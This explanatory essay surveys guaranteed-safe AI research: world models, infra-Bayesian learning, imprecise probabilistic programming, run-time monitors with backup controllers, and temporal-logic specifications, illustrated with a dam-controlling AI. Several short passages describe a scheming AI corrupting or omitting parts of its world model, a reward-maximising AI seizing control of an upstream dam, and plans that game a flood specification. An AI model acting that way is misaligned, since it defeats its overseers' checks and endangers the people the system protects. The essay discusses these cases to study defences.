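The operator of the upstream dam is harder to model than the rain. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a highly accurate and readable model of human behaviour, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them, and requiring the proof to hold for every combination of these behaviours.

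If the upstream gates can pass at most 300 cubic metres of water a second, the set could contain every schedule of releases between 0 and 300. The bound comes from the size of the gates, so nobody has to predict what the operator will decide. A set also allows for people who change their behaviour in response to the AI. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but it may be hard to foresee how the people around it will react to what it did last week.

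The set can easily be so wide that no plan passes, as when it includes a full release upstream that would flood the town whatever the AI does. The engineers could respond by changing the river instead of the model, for instance by fitting a mechanical stop that caps the release at 200.

Many of the risks people worry about have no such stopping point. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how one could soundly over-approximate human psychology when the approach is meant for AI systems able to exploit that psychology. Ammann does not claim that this can be done for conversation. She considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots, and for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out over a large population.

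### Where the set comes from

Experts can write the model themselves and add a margin for error, as they already do for aircraft controllers, epidemics and particle physics. The margin is the difficult part. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. Its makers found the contact between the soft rubber and the ball hardest to model, and approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified error bound, so it could not support a proof.

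A second source is data. Suppose a gate has jammed 12 times in 4,000 operations. A 95% confidence interval for the chance of a jam runs from about 0.16% to 0.52%, and the set could include every probability in that interval. But intervals made this way miss the true value up to 5% of the time, which is 500 times the 1 in 10,000 limit on floods. An interval that misses at most 1 time in 10,000 runs from about 0.07% to 0.8%. A model with 20 such intervals needs each to be even wider, because all 20 must contain their true values at once. The method also assumes that next year's operations resemble last year's. For larger systems, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn a predictive model together with an abstraction of it that can be formally analysed, and cites work in which the abstraction's error can be measured.

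An AI could also write the model as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so defines a distribution over outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect language models trained on human code to write fairly readable programs, and see predictive accuracy as the main challenge. Ammann wants the AI to assist people by suggesting parts of a model, proposing edits and generating surprising consequences for them to consider. She would not fully automate the job, since a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the model. Auditing helps more with errors in what the AI wrote than with omissions. An auditor could check every equation for the river and still not notice that the program leaves out the possibility of debris jamming a gate.

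Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the 2024 paper, would derive safety guarantees from a Bayesian posterior, as he explains in the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. The posterior gives each theory T a probability in the light of the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · P(T)

There are far too many theories to calculate the posterior exactly. Bengio and others therefore train neural networks called generative flow networks to produce each theory with roughly its posterior probability. More training should bring the network's output closer to the true posterior, and the designers can favour theories that keep their meaning when translated into ordinary language and back.

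However, sampling can miss rare harms. If a theory has a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 theories has a 90% chance of missing it. Yet if a flood is certain under that theory, the theory alone uses up the town's whole limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) addresses this by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic, and using them to bound the harm predicted by the unknown true theory. This still requires the true theory to be among the candidates.

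### When every precise hypothesis is false

A Bayesian learner can become very sure of something false if its hypotheses leave out the truth. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that the upstream operator releases water with probability 20% each night or with probability 60%, when the true probability is 40%. After 1,000 nights with 400 releases, a learner that started with even odds favours 60% by about 17 billion to one, and more data will make it more certain. The looser hypothesis that the probability is somewhere between 20% and 60% is true.

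Appel and Kosoy argue that giving the learner more hypotheses can't work in general, because an exact description of the physical world would be far too large for any agent inside the world to compute with. The problem is harder when the environment contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, and if Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption is false. The same could happen on the river if both dams used learning systems.

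Infra-Bayesianism replaces precise hypotheses with partial ones (Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, 2020). In the version Appel and Kosoy use in 2025, a hypothesis M assigns to each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over what the agent will observe. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution always lies in that set. The real distribution can change each time within the set, even in response to the agent's past actions. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more informative than others.

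The full theory also changes how an agent learns, which solves the problem of the abandoned bet. In that example, a bet won $12 if a fair coin landed heads and lost $10 otherwise, and you refused it once a friend told you whether the coin matched a second one, which lands heads with unknown probability u. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps a record of the value that your plan had in the case that didn't happen. If your friend reports a match, the sums are:

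- Value of taking the bet after a match: 11u − 5
- Value already recorded for "no match", where you also planned to take it: 6 − 11u

If you take the bet, the total is $1 for every u. If you refuse, it is 6 − 11u dollars, which falls to −$5 when u = 1. Taking the bet has the better worst case, so you keep to your plan. The drawback is that your choice now depends on what you would have done in a situation that you know did not arise.

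### Worst-case regret

An infra-Bayesian agent judges an action by its lower expected reward:

f_M(a) = min { E_μ[reward] : μ in M(a) }

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism chooses new probabilities for both each round. The lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always plays the second machine.

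In practice the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true and has to learn. Its regret over T rounds is the shortfall from what it could have guaranteed itself by knowing M:

regret = T · max_a f_M(a) − expected total reward,

taken in the worst environment that fits M. In the example, an agent that knew the intervals could guarantee 400 over 1,000 rounds, so one that earns 370 has a regret of 30. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants, it is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. The comparison is with a guarantee and not with the best action in hindsight because, in some of these problems, regret in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

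In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved that regret of order √T is achievable for a large class of problems in which linear equations define the credal sets. Appel and Kosoy then asked which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. Their answer uses the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which roughly measures how much reward an agent could still be losing when the true hypothesis lies within a distance ε of its current beliefs. A problem is learnable if this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent's estimates are good enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the problem.

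The estimates come from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts are far from that hypothesis's credal set. Another bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate reward. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep profiting and the errors must eventually stop. With a million hypotheses, the total squared error stays below about 19 with 99% probability, however long the learning lasts.

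Appel and Kosoy also applied the theory to systems with S states and A actions that run in episodes of H steps, where nature chooses each transition from a set. They proved a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). However, their algorithm is too slow to use in practice.

Kosoy and Pathak found the first fast algorithm for a special case, in which the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball and the constraints are linear. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the average outcomes it considers possible and picks the action with the best worst case inside it. If the observed averages fall too far outside, it enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a fixed factor, so there can't be many. Working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved their bound from order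 T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that slightly more general problems are NP-hard, for instance when the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball. Requiring a ball is a serious restriction, because probabilities over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex.

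Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for very small problems. In one experiment, it chose between two machines that paid out 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better machine could also make the player lose 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of about 40, against 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution therefore protects against a badly wrong prior, but can increase regret when an accurate prior is available.

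A regret bound limits the total reward lost while learning, but a flood in the first week could stay within that limit, so the bound doesn't guarantee safety. A certificate for the dam needs a set of environments that contains the true one before the plan starts. Partial hypotheses make that easier to achieve, which is probably the most useful thing infra-Bayesianism offers a gatekeeper for now.

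### How model error adds up

Even a carefully built set might fail to cover what happens at some step. As with the one-day plan earlier, if a model that has held so far fails at the next step with probability at most e, it holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ, or about exp(−ne) when e is small. If e is one in a million and the plan runs for 100,000 steps,

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

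A plan that never causes a flood in the model could therefore cause one in the real world with a probability of up to 9.5%. A value of e means little without the length of a step, since 100,000 steps last about 11 years if each step is an hour but only about 28 hours if each is a second. To keep the probability of a flood from this error alone below 1 in 10,000, the plan could run for only 100 steps.

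Issuing a new certificate every day helps if people correct the model between certificates. Otherwise, the daily figures multiply to the same 0.905 over 100,000 steps. Testing can't easily establish such a small e. By the earlier calculation for floods, showing with 95% confidence that e is at most one in a million takes about 3 million independent steps without a failure, or 342 years of hourly steps. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from physical limits and generous margins.

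However, 0.905 is a worst case. Model errors often occur together, as when one wrong constant affects either every step or none, and the model is then more likely to hold for the whole period than the formula suggests. Many errors would also be harmless. Widening the set makes e smaller but raises the upper probability of a flood within the model, so the modellers have to balance the two.

### Can people build a set that contains the truth?

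Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes the second premise of the case for guaranteed safe AI, that people, with help from AI, can build a set of models that contains the truth. His main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified software on the Perseverance lander before it reached Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

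Dickson adds that the threats people fear most are too complex to simulate. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to set up such a simulation are also missing. A multi-year Google project mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but expects it to help with modelling only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late.

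The specification can itself allow some probability of harm, as Martinez Suñé pointed out in a comment, so advocates are not promising the zero failure rate that Dickson attributes to them. In reply to the rest of Dickson's objection, Ammann argues that safety requires bounds, not precise predictions. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximations usually reject some safe cases.

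With this test, the proof needs neither a simulated body nor complete starting data. But the test is sound only if it never misses a way into the cell, so somebody would have to solve another hard problem and prove a bound on how each pair of proteins can interact. Zac Hatfield-Dodds had already objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs require quantum chemistry and something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that greatly, but Ammann's example doesn't show how to get the bound. The test also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA, without any virus having to enter a cell by itself.

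Ammann and Dickson disagree less than their titles suggest about where the method works today. Ammann recommends it for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. The dam is a reasonable candidate, since water obeys well-understood laws and gates have a maximum flow. The premise is plausible for these systems. For biology, and for AI systems that deal with people in open-ended ways, nobody has yet shown that a set can be wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough for a useful plan to pass.

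### What a dangerous planner would prove

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to doubts about modelling. The worst scenarios involve an AI that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably. Such an AI must be able to predict the world well, so if AI can become that dangerous, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible.

The argument does show that it would be odd to fear such a planner while insisting that the world is unpredictable, but an attacker can succeed with a much weaker model than a verifier needs. A plan for a catastrophe needs to work only once, and an AI that expects it to succeed half the time may still try it. The AI's model has to be only roughly right about that plan, and the AI can correct mistakes along the way. The town's certificate needs a model that is right about the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 cases before anything happens.

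The planner's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can read. An opaque network that predicts people very well is a Level 1 model, and the gatekeeper needs at least one that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that interpretability and accuracy may conflict in models of human behaviour. Asking the dangerous AI to write out what it knows would again require trusting it, because it could leave out the mechanism it intends to use.

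They offer a more encouraging comparison with chess, whose rules are much simpler than any strategy for playing it well. An auditable model of the world might likewise be simpler than an AI that acts in it. This is plausible for a river, but hydrologists have to discover a river's rules and can miss some, whereas the rules of chess are complete because people made them up.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't justify believing a figure, such as 1 in 10,000, derived from it.

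### Checking the model while the plan runs

If people can't be sure in advance that the set of models contains the true one, they can keep checking with a run-time monitor, which compares what happens with what the models allow. If the model limits the rise of the reservoir to 0.9 metres an hour and the sensors show 1.1, either a sensor or the model is wrong. For random events, the monitor needs a threshold. Suppose the set allows a gate to jam in at most 0.8% of operations, and it jams in 3 of the next 20. The upper probability of at least 3 jams is about 1 in 1,900, which is a good reason to stop trusting the model.

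A guarantee is conditional on the world model, so monitoring is still useful for checking the model against sensor data. This answers a critic who, in another comment on Ammann's post, called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee. Monitoring can't check the whole model, though. If a model badly underestimates the worst storm of the century, its predictions will still match the sensor readings on every ordinary day, and the monitor will raise the alarm only once the storm has begun.

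There must still be time to act by then. Ammann describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler backup can take over. The proof has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety, but not that the advanced controller is always safe. If two more hours of the AI's plan would leave the reservoir too full for the backup to lower without flooding the town, the backup takes over now.

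The monitor may trigger the switch to the backup because the world model is wrong, and a backup that relied on the same model would be just as doubtful. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore give the backup in their self-driving car example its own world model with weaker assumptions. At the dam, the main plan might assume that the inflow stays within today's forecast range, while the backup assumes only that it stays below the largest flood the valley could produce. The backup would have to keep the reservoir lower, so the town would have less drinking water.

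## Combining models under two kinds of uncertainty

A world model of the dam would combine work by specialists who rarely use the same notation. Meteorologists describe rain with random differential equations, and hydraulic engineers describe the river with ordinary ones. A maintenance team might list the states of a gate (working, jammed, under repair) with a probability for each move between them. The upstream operator's decisions have no known probabilities, and the gate software is a program. Writing all this as a single model would be hard. Checking it would be harder, because the numbers of states multiply, so ten parts with ten states each have 10 billion joint states. Modelling and checking the parts separately and then joining the results would be much easier.

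### One language for many kinds of model

In ARIA's April 2024 call for theory proposals, Dalrymple asked for a common language in which people could write and join such parts. It should cover differential equations, probabilistic programs, Markov decision processes (in which an agent picks actions and chance determines what follows) and Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move from place to place). A model should be able to mix chance, Knightian choice and partiality. Partiality means the model produces no answer in some cases, such as when a calculation never finishes.

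Dalrymple listed three ways to join models. A system can switch between regimes, such as normal operation and flood. Two systems can run side by side and match at a boundary, as a river and a reservoir have the same water level where they meet. Or the output of one system can set the parameters of another. People should also be able to prove that one model is a sound abstraction of another, and to change one part without redoing the whole proof. Dalrymple's most ambitious comparison was with Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL.

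Even chance and Knightian choice, without partiality, are awkward to combine.

### A coin and a choice

A fair coin toss sets x to 0 or 1. Someone also picks y, either 0 or 1, and nobody knows the probability of either choice. How likely is it that x equals y?

If the person picks y without any knowledge of x, the answer is exactly ½ however likely the person is to pick 1, as with the two coins in the dilation example. But suppose the person sees the coin first, and picks 1 with probability s if x is 1 and with probability t if x is 0. Then

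P(x = y) = ½s + ½(1 − t),

which can be anything from 0 to 1.

The difference could decide whether a plan for the dam passes. Say there is a 1 in 8,000 chance of a severe storm, which is equally likely to strike the east valley or the west. The town floods only if the upstream operator releases water into the valley where the storm strikes. If the operator fixed the release schedule weeks ago, the probability of a flood is 1 in 16,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the operator can react to the storm, the upper probability is 1 in 8,000 and the plan fails. This could happen without malice if the operator releases water from whichever reservoir is filling up.

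Owen Lynch (2024), in a post also called *Compositional imprecise probability*, describes the general problem that a credal set for each part doesn't determine the joint credal set. One option is to allow only joint distributions in which the parts are independent, and another is to allow every joint distribution that agrees with both parts. For the coin and the choice, the first option gives a probability of ½ and the second allows anything from 0 to 1.

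### Why the order of two lines matters

The usual construction is the convex powerset of distributions, which represents each step of a program by a credal set of possible results. For a coin toss, it takes one distribution from the set that follows heads and one from the set that follows tails, in every possible combination, and averages each pair. For a Knightian choice, it takes everything that could follow either option, together with all the mixtures. Now compare two programs:

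```
Program 1            Program 2

choose y             toss x
toss x               choose y
return x == y        return x == y
```

In Program 1, the toss gives a match with probability ½ whether y is 0 or 1, so the overall probability of a match is exactly ½. In Program 2, a new choice follows each result of the toss, and each choice can give a match any probability from 0 to 1. The average of the two probabilities can therefore also be anything from 0 to 1.

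Each answer is right for some operator. However, only the order of two lines distinguishes the two operators, and neither line uses the other's result. Engineers often draw a model as boxes joined by wires, and such a drawing doesn't show whether the toss or the choice comes first.

In programming theory, the convex powerset is a monad. A monad is a pair of rules for computations that return something richer than a plain value, in this case a credal set. One rule turns a plain value into this richer kind of result, such as the credal set in which that value is certain. The other feeds the result of one step into the next. A monad is commutative if steps that don't use each other's results can always be swapped without changing the answer. The convex powerset monad isn't commutative, as the two programs show.

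Simply declaring that the steps may swap doesn't work. Liell-Cock and Staton repeat a known argument that uses only three plausible laws: a toss and a choice can swap places, picking between two identical options changes nothing, and the order in which one lists the options doesn't matter. Write toss(t, u) for a fair toss between t and u, and choose(t, u) for a Knightian choice between them. Then

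choose(t, u)

= toss(choose(t, u), choose(t, u)), since the options are identical

= toss(choose(t, u), choose(u, t)), since the order of options doesn't matter

= choose(toss(t, u), toss(u, t)), by swapping the toss and the choice

= choose(toss(t, u), toss(t, u)), since the order of options doesn't matter

= toss(t, u), since the options are identical.

The laws would therefore require treating every unknown choice as a fair coin flip, which is the false precision credal sets were supposed to remove. Earlier constructions avoid this by omitting at least one law, and the convex powerset omits the swap law.

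### Naming the choices

In the version of their work presented at the POPL conference in January 2025, Liell-Cock and Staton solve the problem by naming every Knightian choice. The command `knight(a)` returns the choice named `a`. If two branches of a program use the same name, they get the same choice.

An operator who fixes the schedule in advance needs only one name. An operator who sees the weather first needs two, a₁ for the decision when x is 1 and a₂ for the decision when x is 0. There are then four ways to settle the choices:

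| a₁ (y if x = 1) | a₂ (y if x = 0) | P(x = y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | ½ |

With a single name, a₁ and a₂ are the same choice, so only the first and last rows are possible and the answer is ½. With two names, all four rows are possible, and mixing them can give any value from 0 to 1.

Formally, a program with a set of names A is a function that maps each of the 2^|A| ways to settle the choices to an ordinary probability distribution over results. Once the choices are settled, only chance remains, so reordering independent coin tosses doesn't change the distribution.

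If two teams both name a choice "a", joining their models could turn two unrelated choices into one. Liell-Cock and Staton prevent this with a graded monad, which attaches a label, called a grade, to each computation. Here the grade records the names that a program uses. Joining two programs combines their grades and keeps the two sets of names separate.

### Two theorems about names

Liell-Cock and Staton prove in their first theorem that using names to join programs never gives a wider credal set than using the convex powerset, and sometimes gives a narrower one. If the operator's schedule is fixed but the program tosses for the storm first, the convex powerset gives an upper probability of 1 in 8,000, so a gatekeeper using this bound would reject a plan that meets the limit. With a single name, the bound is 1 in 16,000 whichever line comes first.

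This tighter bound holds only if the names are chosen correctly. Using one name for the operator means assuming that the decision doesn't depend on where the storm strikes. If that assumption is false, the certificate may understate the risk by a factor of two. People therefore need to audit the names along with the rest of the world model. When they don't know what the operator can see, separate names are safer.

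The second theorem, on maximality, concerns whether one could discard the names once a component is finished and keep only its credal set. Suppose one component returns the choice a and another returns the opposite of a. Each returns 1 with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1, so they have the same credal set. Suppose each is then used in a larger program that flips a fair coin to decide whether to return the component's output or a itself. With the first component, the program always returns a, so its probability of returning 1 is still anywhere from 0 to 1, whereas with the second that probability is exactly ½.

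Liell-Cock and Staton prove that if their theory treated any more programs as equal, it would either equate some programs with different credal sets or lose the laws that let people join and rearrange programs freely. For a safety proof, a credal set is therefore enough to report the risk of a finished system but not enough to describe a part that will go into a larger one.

### From theory to code and diagrams

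In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) implemented the theory as a library of about 1,200 lines for the programming language Haskell. The compiler tracks the names, and if two parts that run in sequence share a name, it rejects the program until the programmer renames one. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the probability that it arrives after two moves is between 0.36 and 0.81.

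The library translates a program into binary decision diagrams, which are compact flow charts of yes-or-no questions with one question for each toss or choice. The questions for tosses have fixed probabilities, and those for Knightian choices have probabilities that stay open until someone asks for a bound. The library then offers three ways to calculate it:

- The exact method tries every way to settle the choices. This takes about a million runs for 20 choices and a trillion for 40.
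- The gradient method starts in the middle and repeatedly adjusts the open probabilities to make the result worse. It is much faster with many choices, but it can stop before it reaches the true worst case.
- The interval method goes through the diagram once, with each open probability replaced by the whole range from 0 to 1. Its bounds always contain the true ones, but they may be far too wide.

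The interval method is loose partly because it doesn't require the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1. For the coin and the choice made in advance, it gives a range from 0 to 1 when the exact answer is ½. It could still be a useful first check for a gatekeeper, since a plan passes if even the loose upper bound is below the limit. The gradient method can show that a plan fails by finding a dangerous case, but it can't show that a plan is safe. Finding exact bounds is #P-hard in general (at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle), so even better software will probably still take exponential time in some cases.

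*String Diagrams for Graded Monoidal Theories, with an Application to Imprecise Probability* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) gives a variant of the theory a graphical form. In a string diagram, boxes stand for operations and wires carry data between them, and sliding the boxes along the wires doesn't change the meaning. In the paper's diagrams, ordinary data runs from left to right, and the unknown choices enter from below on separate wires.

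They started from a complete set of rules for probabilistic circuits and added a source of unknown bits. Under one new rule, making an unknown bit and throwing it away is the same as never making it. They proved that the combined rules are complete for programs with yes-or-no values, so if two diagrams describe the same process, the rules can turn one into the other. A proof that two models are equal can therefore be a list of redrawing steps, each easy to check.

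### Joining proofs about systems that keep running

Engineers often use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system that has to work for decades, such as a dam, stays near its target. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that falls as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum coming to rest. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) shows how to build such proofs from proofs about the system's parts.

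In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component comes with a contract. Suppose a component in state s gives the output v(s) and, after an input i, moves to the state u(s, i). The contract names a set of safe states, an assumption about the input and a guarantee about the output. It holds if

s is safe and i meets the assumption ⇒ u(s, i) is safe

s is safe ⇒ v(s) meets the guarantee.

Joining several components then requires checking only their connections. The components' guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, must imply every component's assumption.

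For example, let two reservoirs share a pipe, and let x and y be the distances in metres of their levels from their targets (negative if the water is too low). Suppose that after each hour the new values are

0.5x + 0.4y for the first reservoir

0.5y + 0.4x for the second.

If both levels start the hour within a metre of their targets, both end it within 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 metres. The first reservoir's contract assumes that y is within a metre and guarantees the same for x, while the second's assumes it for x and guarantees it for y. Each guarantee supplies the other's assumption, so neither level is ever more than a metre from its target. Each contract uses this hour's levels to prove something about the next hour's, so the argument is not circular. The larger of the two distances is a Lyapunov function for the pair, since it shrinks by at least 10% an hour. After a day it is at most 8 centimetres.

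Capucci and Myers prove a general rule of this kind that covers simple state machines, partially observable Markov decision processes, and differential equations with inputs. The components can run in parallel, in a chain or in a feedback loop. Under a companion rule, a certificate for a coarse model carries over to any detailed system that the model correctly simplifies.

Their work belongs to categorical systems theory, which uses category theory, the mathematics of how things compose. *Doctrines of Dynamical Systems* (Myers, 2023) starts from the idea that a system interacts with its environment through an interface, and that complex systems consist of smaller ones. The same approach covers systems such as Petri nets, circuits and Markov decision processes. A related paper, *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (Ames, Moeller and Tabuada, 2025), gives general axioms under which a system is stable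 exactly when it has a Lyapunov function.

### What the language still lacks

Liell-Cock and Staton's theory covers only finitely many outcomes, but a reservoir's level can be any number in a range. Dividing the range into bands works for one quantity, but three quantities with 100 bands each give a million states. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann still listed models beyond finite and discrete state spaces as a goal.

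The Haskell library supports conditioning on an observation. If somebody reports that at least one of x and y is 1, the library updates separately for each possible value of y, so the probability that both are 1 ranges from 0 (if y is 0) to ½ (if y is 1). However, conditioning breaks one of the basic laws. Sarkis and Zanasi point out that an observation can affect the result even if no later step uses it, so it is no longer safe to delete steps whose results go unused.

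Recursion is harder because a loop that runs until a storm passes could involve an unlimited number of Knightian choices, and the resulting credal set may not have a finite list of corners to check. The library can repeat a step a fixed number of times, which is enough for a 24-hour plan. But modeling an operator who reacts to the weather requires a separate name for every possible history. If each hour is simply wet or dry, 24 hourly decisions require about 34 million names. The convex powerset avoids listing the histories because it lets each choice depend on everything before it.

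The named-choice language also does not allow feedback, which a dam involves because its gates change the water level and the level determines how the gates should move. Capucci and Myers's contracts allow feedback, but the rule for the reservoirs shows only that the levels stay within a metre if every assumption holds. It gives no probability, such as 1 in 10,000, for a pump that sometimes breaks.

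Contracts are the most promising answer to Dalrymple's request for a way to re-check a system with little work after a change. If engineers replace a pump and the new one meets the old contract, the proofs about everything else remain valid. This is not true of the bounds in the Haskell library, because the worst case depends on the whole program and a change to one part can alter it. Ammann's thesis describes a database that would check new facts as they arrive without re-checking everything already in it, but this too is a goal. Capucci and Myers also leave practical tools to future work.

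### Is the machinery too heavy?

A team with one river simulator and one controller may see little use for graded monads. Dalrymple anticipated this difficulty in the call, which invited proposals from people who could explain the "more arcane mathematical concepts" to engineers. A more general theory can also be less expressive. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory II* (2025), the sequel to *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, concedes that a minimal set of axioms cannot express many natural ideas from the classical theory. Unnamed choices are a simpler alternative to named ones. According to Liell-Cock and Staton, the language noDice has state-of-the-art algorithms for programs with unnamed choices, although the order of independent steps then matters again.

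Ammann replies that committing to any one modelling language would limit what people could verify. Petri nets, circuits and string diagrams are all diagrams in the sense of category theory, meaning objects related by specific rules, so one system could store and combine them. Users also don't need to see most of the mathematics. Programs in the Haskell library look much like ordinary Haskell, and the compiler does the bookkeeping.

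This reply is convincing for named choices, because two teams could easily link their unknowns by accident, and an engineer can fix a duplicate-name error without knowing what a monad is. The case for a single foundation under every kind of model is weaker, because none of this work has yet combined models of a river, a gate and an operator from three modelling traditions into one checked model. Until someone does, a team that needs a certificate soon has good reason to stay with the tools it already knows.

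## Writing "avoid catastrophic side effects" as a formula

Once people have a model of the river, the gates and the upstream operator, they still have to state what a plan must not do in it. "Unlikely to flood the town" is too vague, because a checker can only compare a proof with a formula.

### Probability and time in one formula

Probabilistic temporal logic is a language for such formulas. The best-known version, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), comes from a 1994 paper by Hansson and Jonsson, and Dalrymple and colleagues name it as one way to write specifications. It adds symbols for time and probability to ordinary logic. The limit for a one-day plan becomes

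P≤0.0001 [ F≤24 flood ]

F stands for "finally", and the line reads: "The probability that a flood happens at some time in the next 24 hours is at most 1 in 10,000." A formula can also fix the order of events:

P≥0.999 [ ¬overflow U≤48 calm ]

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Read aloud, this is: "With probability at least 99.9%, the storm passes within 48 hours and the reservoir doesn't overflow before then." A third formula puts one probability inside another:

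P≥1 [ G≤24 ( jammed ⇒ P≥0.99 [ F≤2 backup ] ) ]

G stands for "globally". The formula means that it is certain that, at every moment of the next 24 hours, if a gate is jammed, the backup controller has at least a 99% chance of taking over within two hours.

With a set of models, the first formula limits the upper probability of a flood.

### Why a limit and not a reward

Much research on AI safety describes good behaviour with a reward function, a number that the AI tries to make as large as possible. Suppose the dam's AI earned more reward the less likely a flood became. Even after emptying the reservoir, it could gain a little more by taking control of the dam upstream, so it would never have a reason to stop. If it only had to keep the chance of a flood within a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would gain nothing by going further once its plan met that limit.

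Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely. Such a specification can be a bounded reward function but not an open-ended score for the state of the world. Specifications can also express things that rewards typically can't, such as a comparison between two runs of the same system.

A limit removes only some of the pressure on the specification, because the AI still has a task, such as saving water, and the best plan for that task will often be one the specification only just permits. If the formula defines a flood by the gauge at the town bridge, a plan that floods the streets behind the gauge will pass. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and accept that a specification for a strong planner may have to be very accurate.

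### The formula in ARIA's thesis

The first formula above counts every flood against the plan, even one that no plan could have prevented. Dalrymple's thesis of 2024 gives an example of a specification that counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing:

E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

- ω is one complete way for the unknowns to turn out, such as how much rain falls each hour and when a pump fails. Ω is the source from which chance picks ω.
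- S is the slot in the world model for whatever makes the decisions. WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) is the history that follows when the AI's controller fills that slot.
- WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω) is the history that follows from the same ω when the AI does nothing.
- Harmed(v) is true of a history in which person v comes to harm.
- ∃v:V means "there is a person v in the population V", and ∧ means "and".
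- E is the average over ω. The statement in brackets counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, so its average is a probability.

The whole formula means that, with the AI in control, there is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

Suppose that only three kinds of storm matter, and that a flood always reaches the same houses:

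| Storm | Probability | AI in control | AI does nothing | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 in 1,000 | dry | flood | no |
| Extreme | 1 in 5,000 | flood | flood | no |
| One that the AI misjudges | 1 in 20,000 | flood | dry | yes |

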